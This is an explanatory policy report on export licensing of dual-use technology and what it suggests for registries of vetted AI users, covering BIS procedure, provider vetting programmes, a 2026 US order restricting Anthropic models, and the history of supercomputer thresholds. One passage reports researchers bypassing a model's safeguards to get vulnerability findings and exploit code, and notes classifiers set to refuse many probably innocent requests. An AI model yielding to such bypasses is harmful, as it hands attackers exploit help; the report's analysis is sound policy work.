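# International registration and licensing of dual-use technologies, and what it suggests for AI end-user registries

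## What an AI end-user registry is, and how dual-use controls work

A dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses and also uses in weapons or attacks. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen, and a precise machine tool can cut turbine blades or missile parts. Governments usually require permission for such items instead of banning them. They publish lists of controlled items, ask who wants one and why, and sometimes send an official to inspect the item after delivery. Powerful AI models pose the same problem. A model that finds security flaws in a bank's software can help the bank or a thief. AI companies have begun to reserve some of their most capable models for customers they have approved.

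An AI end-user registry would record those approvals. It is a list of the verified people or organisations that may use a restricted model or capability, with the terms of their access. ("End user" is an export-control term for whoever finally uses an item, as distinct from the buyer or a middleman.) For example, an entry might name a security engineer at a city-owned Finnish water utility who may use a model with strong hacking skills to look for flaws in the utility's own control software. Her access might be at the second of three levels and lapse on 30 June 2027, though the provider could revoke it sooner. Most of these details can go out of date, because engineers change jobs and utilities change owners, so the expiry date forces somebody to check them again.

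*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers get, outlines an application process for such a list. Defenders would apply and, for higher levels of access, describe the intended use and name the staff involved. The developer or a third party would then check the applicant. Access would last until the next revalidation or until a particular job is finished, such as patching one piece of software. For the riskiest models, the paper suggests secured terminals inside controlled buildings.

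Most AI users would never appear in the registry. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) leaves its bottom tier, meant for education and training, open to anonymous use. From the middle tier up, users must identify themselves and their usage is recorded. Only vetted organisations can use the top tier, where the provider logs everything.

### Registries of models and of chips

Most writing about AI registries concerns models, not their users. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers tell governments, in confidence, how large their models were, how they had trained them and what the models could do. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a detailed design. Before deploying a model, a developer would file an entry covering, among other things, the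 computing power used in training, the security around the model and any test results, and would review the entry twice a year. Both proposals would also require users to use only registered models, but neither would require developers to disclose users' names.

A chip-use registry would track the work that chips do, rather than just the chips themselves. In the simpler version that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, data-centre operators record whether a job trains a model or runs one, which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. The paper rates this as weak evidence, since an operator could split one large job into what look like several small ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to a registry of people. Cloud companies would verify any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing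 power, log what that customer does, and check the name against global watchlists. This would catch someone who wants to train a model, but it could miss someone who misuses a finished model through an ordinary account, because that person may never rent a chip.

### Registration, licence and customer check

Driving illustrates the difference between registration, licensing and customer checks. When an owner registers a car, the authority records who owns it without judging whether that person should have one. A driving licence gives a person permission to drive, and driving without one is an offence. A car rental company, which needs to know who is taking its car, checks the customer's licence, compares the photograph with the customer's face and takes a credit card. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and a private firm carries it out.

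Regulators often combine registration and licensing. Under the EU's chemicals law, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, a firm that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it, while substances of high concern need special authorisation. Their own model registry requires only registration and explicitly excludes licensing. A user registry can't exclude it, because a provider must check who a person is and someone must approve them before they join the list of permitted users, so each entry in effect records a licence.

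Checking customers also puts their privacy at risk. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers. In *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, listed the data at stake: names, addresses, card numbers, telephone numbers, and the internet address and time of every visit to the account. The group wanted companies to collect less data and keep it for a shorter time.

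The libertarian Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* raises a broader objection. It argues that KYC makes sense only if someone can tell risky transactions from routine ones and if milder remedies have failed. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, but security work with an AI model has no such clear threshold, and Cato expects officials to apply the checks too broadly and deter honest firms. This is a good argument against checking everybody, but a much weaker one against a short list for the strongest models. Cato itself allows that KYC may be reasonable for early access to state-of-the-art systems in critical areas.

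### One export, from application to delivery

Suppose a US company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a turbine maker abroad. It first checks the control list, a published catalogue of items that need a licence, defined mostly by technical thresholds. If the company cannot tell whether its tool is on the list, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports. *Part 750* of BIS's export regulations, which covers how applications are handled, allows the bureau 14 days to answer.

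If the tool needs a licence, the company applies online. According to a guide in the National Law Review, the application usually includes the item's specifications, quantity and value; the names, addresses and owners of the end user and of anyone who receives the goods on the way; what those firms do; and a specific statement of what the tool is for. The invented registry entry above has similar fields.

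Within nine days of registering the application, BIS approves it, announces that it intends to refuse, sends it back, or passes it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may all review it. They have 30 days to recommend an answer, and if a department doesn't respond, BIS assumes it has no objection. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process has a 90-day limit, though some steps, such as consulting a foreign government, don't count toward it.

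BIS may also ask for a pre-licence check, in which officials establish that the buyer exists, is reliable and has described itself truthfully. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision. Such checks are rare. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, and completed 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025 (the two periods do not quite match). In nearly every case, BIS judges the buyer from documents and intelligence files.

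A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It normally lasts four years. The exporter must give any conditions in writing to the parties they bind, and cannot transfer the licence to another company without written approval. If the end user changes owner, the exporter should apply again. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can also revoke a licence without notice, stop a shipment, or order a ship at sea to unload at any port of call.

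After delivery, BIS has fewer options. It can arrange a post-shipment verification, a visit to check whether the tool is where it should be and is being used as the buyer said it would be. BIS completed 1,786 of these visits in fiscal 2025. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2026) found that for China and Hong Kong they reach less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. An empty workshop is good evidence of diversion, meaning that the tool has gone to a user or use that nobody approved, but finding this out doesn't recover the tool.

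### Controls that do not depend on the list

No control list is complete, and a determined weapons programme can do a lot with unlisted parts. Catch-all controls address this by requiring a licence based on the user or the intended use, even for unlisted goods. In US law, they cover even low-risk goods when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, of a prohibited purpose. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) includes such rules for microprocessors bound for military users and for organisations on the Entity List, which face special licence requirements. In July 2025, BIS announced a $95 million settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to Entity List parties in China.

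Technology can be exported without leaving the country. A US university that shows controlled technology to a visiting foreign researcher in its own laboratory has legally exported it to that researcher's country. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains this rule, which depends on nationality and does not apply to permanent residents. The rule carries over to AI rather directly, since a hosted model can answer a foreign national in the United States as easily as one abroad. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a June 2026 US order on two of Anthropic's models that also distinguished between people by nationality.

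Licensing is simpler for companies, because a BIS licence to release technology to a firm also covers the firm's regular, permanent foreign employees at the licensed site, unless a licence condition restricts this. An AI registry would face the same choice between approving an employer and approving each individual user.

### Who agrees the rules, and who licenses

Five international bodies matter most here, and only two of them rest on binding treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to verify that states are not building weapons. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept these inspections, but the agency cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The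 Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds 193 member states, and it may send inspectors to any of them. The other three bodies are groups of exporting governments. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear exports, the Australia Group covers ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods. Their members agree on common lists and guidelines by consensus, but these are not binding in international law. A list gains legal force only when a government, or the EU for its members, writes it into legislation.

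International dual-use control is mostly a set of national systems with similar lists. States agree on the rules together, and national offices handle the licensing. The machine-tool company applies to BIS, not to Wassenaar. A German competitor would apply to a German office, which might read the same list entry and reach a different decision about the same buyer.

### Shipped goods and hosted models

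Much of the procedure above exists because the machine tool leaves the supplier's possession. The office has only one good chance to refuse, so it spends two months on the paperwork and afterwards relies on occasional visits.

A hosted AI model stays on computers that the provider runs or rents, and customers send requests to it. The provider can record every request and reduce or end a customer's access at any time. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already use identity checks, monitoring and revocation in their restricted programmes for security work. No export office has ever had this much control over a delivered item, so BIS has to make the right decision before delivery. An AI provider can instead admit an applicant on moderate evidence, monitor what they do and reverse a mistake the same day.

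The advantage disappears for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Even with a hosted model, the provider cannot be sure who is using an account. Its logs may not show the user's purpose, because defenders and attackers word a request to find a flaw in much the same way. And once a model has written a working attack program, the customer has a copy that the provider cannot recover by cutting off the account.

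Revocation also applies only to the provider that imposes it. Each company sets its own criteria for trusting and suspending users, as Biometric Update points out, so a customer removed by one company can try another. This is the main reason a shared registry would be worth having.

As of early December 2026, no international registry of AI users appears to exist, and no government or international body appears to have formally proposed one. Recent international initiatives have other aims. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution for advanced AI, which would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In October, about 400 scientists asked for a registry of security incidents, according to Report's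 *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In a paper published by Aspen Digital, Comcast staff call for public rules on who gets advanced access to models with strong cyber skills, and say that this needs no new licensing regime.

The closest thing to an AI end-user registry is national. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, it told the US government which partners were participating. By July the government was approving the partner lists of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNBC sources cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), although the White House called participation voluntary. It was unclear how a company gets onto the "trusted partner" list, as The Information reported in *Confusion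 Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

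## How access to the strongest AI models is restricted today

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The group began with roughly 50 members, and on 2 June Anthropic said it would expand it to about 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its newest models, and the company found that it could not tell which of its users were foreign.

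### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had the company's strictest model safeguards to date (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the successor to Mythos Preview, the April model that some accounts confuse it with.

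Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

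Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic began restoring the model to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

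The government cleared the more dangerous version for some organisations four days before it cleared the safer version for anyone. One reason must be that those organisations defend hospitals, banks and similar institutions. Another is probably that Anthropic already had a list of Mythos 5 customers from which officials could pick names. It had no such list for Fable 5. The Mythos 5 list covered only organisations, so Anthropic could know that a bank was a customer without knowing which of the bank's analysts held foreign passports. This is why the list did not keep the model available on 12 June.

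The second letter avoided this problem by also exempting the partners' foreign employees, much as an ordinary BIS licence does, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. But the exemption did not cover partners abroad. Even a carefully vetted engineer at a Finnish water utility would have had to wait until the end of the month.

The first letter also required Anthropic's own foreign employees, such as an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, to have a licence to use the models the company was selling. The second letter exempted these employees for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, although the two share the same underlying model. This arrangement lasted only four days, but the problem could return because AI companies employ many people from abroad. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, warned that on a broad reading of the first letter, any AI firm might need licences for foreign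 staff who develop or maintain its systems, whether they work in the United States or elsewhere.

### The legal grounds

Export lawyers call the first letter an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell an individual company that a particular export needs a licence, even if the control list doesn't require one. It sent some to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China, but it had never before used one for an AI model.

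Commerce claimed two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to place interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. BIS's regulations allow it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown saw several problems with this. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy of it. Export law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not name that item.

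Treating access as an export was a larger step, because a hosted model never leaves the provider's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. If BIS already had that authority, there would be little need for the bill. (The analysis predates a November 2026 BIS rule on remote computing.)

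The letter's licence requirement was also much broader than the risk it cited. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Commerce applied the requirement to every foreign person, so even a Canadian paralegal needed permission. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada that had been using Fable 5, faced roughly this situation. It sued to have the letter struck down, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to negotiate rather than challenge the letter in court.

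### What weaker models could do

During the shutdown, Anthropic checked whether the Amazon researchers had obtained anything only Fable 5 could provide. It found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small and cheap models, could produce the same demonstration exploit code.

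Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government and Amazon reviewed the same report with the company and could have objected if the result was wrong. If the result was right, the letter denied foreign users help that they could get immediately from a Chinese competitor.

Officials still had reason to worry about bypasses in general, although on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon technique was a poor example of the danger. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass that worked on a wide range of requests would therefore give any Fable 5 subscriber roughly what Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. The Amazon technique was much narrower, and Anthropic knew of no universal bypass at the end of June. But the company also thinks it is probably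 impossible to make any model completely resistant to such techniques.

Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin, because a classifier cannot determine whether the person asking for help with a vulnerability owns the software. The practical case for checking users is that a company that doesn't know who they are must either refuse a lot of honest security work or help some attackers.

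### Executive Order 14409 and its trusted partners

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to promise a gentler approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, agencies were to design a voluntary framework for the developers of those models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners.

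The order contains no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq points out. There is a hint in another section, which directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these operators have the security staff of a large technology company, so selecting for technical skill could easily leave them out.

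OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early trial of the idea, before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with the limited preview for partners known to the government. The preview started on 26 June, the same day as the second letter to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" in a public post and said the company was working towards general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

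### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some readers accepted this. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Her comment came before the letter to Anthropic. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also described the order as stopping short of formal licensing. It focused more on the risk that the order would be too weak, because major developers might decline to take part or the government might define covered models too narrowly.

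Critics on both the right and the left disagreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* argued on 26 June 2026 that the order had created involuntary licensing, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they do. After seeing the government force a rival's product off the market, OpenAI could hardly treat the next request as optional.

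The critics are largely right about the effect. The disclaimer limits only what one section of the order authorises, and a later section preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore use export law ten days later without breaching the order's text. Its letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement in the strict sense, because giving a foreigner access without permission would have been unlawful. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, because OpenAI seems to have been legally free to refuse but waited for approval anyway.

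As of the summer of 2026, this arrangement gave neither AI companies nor utilities hoping to become trusted partners the procedures that normally come with licensing, such as a published control list and a deadline for decisions. As an example of where this could lead, the Center for American Progress says the White House could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The think tank still wants Congress to grant presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, but with compulsory disclosure and court review.

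The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition asked the president to release it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

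By December the administration also had an "AI accord" with leading companies. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors, forming board committees and setting up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern how models and companies behave and don't cover who may use a model.

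### Applying to OpenAI's Daybreak

AI companies do most of the checking of users themselves. OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work, and some can use models built for that work.

| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Code review, patching and threat modelling, with ordinary refusals |
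| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, for malware analysis, incident response and similar work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | Fewer refusals on stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | OpenAI's newest specialised security model |

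An independent security researcher who wants access to Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Before she can verify her identity, she must turn on a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security and register a hardware key, a small physical device that holds a login credential nobody can copy to another machine.

The verification company Persona then checks her identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes this as a check of a government identity document, KYC checks, and other signals such as the health of her device. OpenAI may also ask what defensive work she plans to do. It then weighs her identity, the intended use, the risk, and her ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion is unusual, since a bank, for example, doesn't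 normally consider whether a new customer will benefit the banking industry.

Biometric Update reports that individuals needed a hardware key from 1 September 2026, but OpenAI tells existing users that they had until 1 October. OpenAI's date is the better guide, and the company may have extended the deadline. The key is meant to ensure that only the person Persona checked can use the account. A thief with the researcher's password can't log in without the key, but the researcher could still lend it to a friend without the login system detecting it.

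A company applies through one of its administrators, who may have to describe the firm's security capabilities, the work it plans to do and the OpenAI workspace it will use. OpenAI may verify the organisation as a whole instead of checking each employee's identity document. After approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator turns it on for chosen people or projects, and it must also be turned on for each request. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from internet addresses on an approved list.

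Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for their customers. Otherwise, OpenAI could vet one company and end up serving thousands of users it had not vetted.

The researcher can lose her approval and return to the standard level of access if she turns off Advanced Account Security or removes her only hardware key. Correcting the setting does not restore her approval. She has to verify her identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. If the identity check fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the result or explain the checks behind it.

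Users can lose access without having done anything wrong. OpenAI found a fault in its own verification process and removed access from the Daybreak Blue users affected. It apologised, but they too had to reapply under the current rules, and it did not promise to restore their access. This is an annoyance for a hobbyist, but a freelance consultant could lose a client over it. If several companies shared a registry, one faulty entry could shut the consultant out of all of them.

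### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic first gave access to organisations it had selected and has gradually allowed others to apply. In August it made Mythos 5 available inside its own security product, with partners' products to follow. Its Cyber Verification Program, under which its models refuse fewer requests from verified security professionals, once had a single level of access and did not include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* now describes three levels. Companies on its enterprise plan or developer platform can apply for any of them, and people on personal plans such as Pro can apply for one, called Defense Access.

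Applicants use an online portal. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, every level includes Mythos 5.1. A successful applicant on a personal plan can therefore now use a stronger successor to the model that about 50 organisations had in April. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic runs a separate verification programme for life-science researchers.

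People who don't apply can still use the ordinary models to review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own software. They are more likely to get refusals when they analyse malware or test whether an exploit works. This division is sensible because most programmers never need to do either.

The widening of access fits Anthropic's view of how long restriction can last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that view, vetted access gives defenders a head start that loses value every month. A registry that took two years to negotiate would be too late for Mythos 5 and would have to be designed for later models.

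Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses Persona for identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual shows a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data, and to share it only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires it.

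New privacy terms covering such checks took effect on 8 July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned, and several observers connected the two. HSF Kramer wrote that Anthropic had presumably changed its terms to comply with the government's letter. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* also suggested that the company wanted to bring its blocked models back.

The dates suggest that the policy update was not a response to the letter. Anthropic updated the policy on 8 June, four days before the letter, and had announced its work with Persona in April, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, also called the change "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

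The terms would have been a poor response to the letter anyway. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, they cover only personal accounts, not business customers or developers who build on Claude. Identity documents also don't always show nationality. Gizmodo notes that driving licences in most US states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. Even a foreign passport might not have shown that a user counted as foreign, because the usual deemed-export rule does not treat permanent US residents as foreign.

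### Who holds the names

Both companies now have something like a registry for their restricted models, but the users' names are held in different places. OpenAI can connect an individual Daybreak Blue user to an identity document. For a corporate customer, it may know only the firm, while the firm's administrator knows which employees have access. The provider's list is enough for a government to admit or exclude particular organisations, as with the exemption of 26 June, but applying a rule to individuals also requires the employer's records.

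Complying with the letter of 12 June depended on knowing each person's nationality, which Anthropic had not collected. Many employers know their workers' nationalities from hiring them, so Anthropic could in principle have asked each corporate customer to sort its own staff, but not in 90 minutes. It had no employer to ask about its millions of ordinary subscribers. A provider without this information can only serve everyone or no one, whatever the rule requires.

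Recording every user's nationality in advance could avoid this, but it would mean collecting passports even from people who only want help with tasks like writing a cover letter. The purpose would be to prepare for another government order like the one that lasted 18 days. For a model like Mythos 5, which has a few hundred vetted organisations as users, the record would be small and much easier to justify. But the government's letter also applied to Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the general public, and a registry of restricted users would not have covered that model.

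## Deciding what is controlled: lists, thresholds and their revision

Any registry of AI users needs a rule for which models it covers. Export officials need the same kind of rule when they write a control list, but they can seldom measure a technology's danger directly. In the 1990s, US officials feared that fast computers would help foreign laboratories design nuclear weapons or submarines. They used speed as a proxy for that danger, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which a manufacturer can calculate from the design before taking an order. They required a licence for computers above a threshold, which varied by destination.

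This made the exporter's job fairly easy. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gives the example of a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation going to a civilian customer in India. The limit for such customers was 7,000, so the seller needed no individual licence. But the supercomputer threshold had two problems: speed may be a poor guide to danger, and any number goes out of date as computers improve.

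### From 195 to 190,000

In the 1980s, only the United States and Japan made supercomputers in any quantity, and the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports. By the early 1990s, their agreement required security precautions for machines above 195 MTOPS. Within a couple of years, that limit was restricting sales of engineers' desktop workstations (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). Workstation makers lobbied hard, and in 1993 the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500.

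The 1996 rule sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, made up of Western Europe, Japan and a few others, had no limit. Tier 2, which included South Korea and Poland, had a limit of 10,000. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit depended on the buyer. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The table follows the Tier 3 limit, using figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

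| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | Supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| 1993 | 2,000 | Supercomputers, under the new US definition |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (military buyers: 2,000) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (military buyers: 6,500) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (military buyers: 12,500) |
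| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The threshold rose from 195 to 190,000, a factor of about 974, in a little over eight years, doubling about every ten months. This overstates the pace somewhat, because the early figures defined a supercomputer and the later ones applied to a single group of countries. For civilian buyers in Tier 3 alone, the limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Much of that rise came late, as the limit increased ninefold between February 2000 and January 2002.

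Cheap, fast processors were the main cause. In 2002 one Intel Itanium chip ran at 6,500 MTOPS, more than three times the 1993 definition of a supercomputer. The last number in the table comes from a server with 32 of these chips, which ran at roughly 190,000 MTOPS. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, many ordinary office PCs would have needed a licence for export to a civilian firm in Shanghai.

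Buyers could also split a calculation among many small linked computers. None of these needed a licence, however fast the whole cluster was. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave such clusters as one reason the government raised the limit to 85,000 in January 2001.

### The auditors' objections

The 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS had a sensible basis. Officials expected computers up to that speed to be on open sale around the world within two years, and they found a significant number of strategic uses at 10,000 MTOPS and above. The limit therefore freed only the computers they thought they could not control, and still required a licence for those powerful enough for the strategic uses.

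That gap closed within about four years. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), Senate testimony by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, listed military uses by the computer speed they needed. Nuclear blast simulation used machines of about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS, and submarine design used machines above that. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had urged strict control of important military applications at 20,000 and above. The limit reached exactly 20,000 in February 2000 and passed it that August. In his 1999 report to Congress, the president admitted that the range he was releasing had significant military uses, which would have justified controls if the computers had not been so widely available.

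The case for each increase depended on whether the computers were widely available. Johnson objected that the government had relied on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce rather than on what they had sold. When GAO asked for a definition of "controllability", Commerce named three factors: sales volume, the type of processor, and how easily foreign users could assemble and maintain the machines. It gave no numerical thresholds for these factors and did not define "widely available".

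The government justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002. The prediction came from the industry, which wanted a higher limit. The government named ten companies as makers of the server. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making it. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make it.

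The law also required the president to examine the military uses of the newly released computers and their effect on national security. GAO found little relevant analysis of either. Defense officials told the auditors that the market and the government's view of what it could control, rather than military applications, had determined the limit. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own needs. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already found that officials made no threat assessment before the 1995 decision.

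Commerce replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly and that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to drop computers from their list. It also quoted GAO's 2000 finding that the controls were ineffective because they could not stop buyers from linking small computers. The State Department accepted that the study had gaps but maintained that nobody could control these machines any longer. It wrote that most weapons calculations would run on uncontrolled computers and take only slightly longer. GAO answered with a 2001 Defense Department study that found clusters less capable than single large machines, though Defense officials disagreed among themselves about this.

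GAO was right that the analysis was missing, and State was probably right about where the market was going. The server forecast seems to have been premature rather than absurd. But waiting a year would have done the industry very little harm, since Commerce received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them. Even if a control is bound to fail, a government should still want to know what its rivals will be able to do once it fails.

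The unit, MTOPS, was also a problem because it measured a processor's theoretical speed and left out factors such as how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. By 2002 neither industry nor government considered it a valid measure, but Congress had written it into a defence law, so Commerce could raise the threshold but not replace the unit. Wassenaar agreed on a different measure, weighted teraflops, in December 2005. If Congress sets a threshold for AI models, it would do better to let a regulator choose the unit.

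### Encryption and the registration of ordinary software

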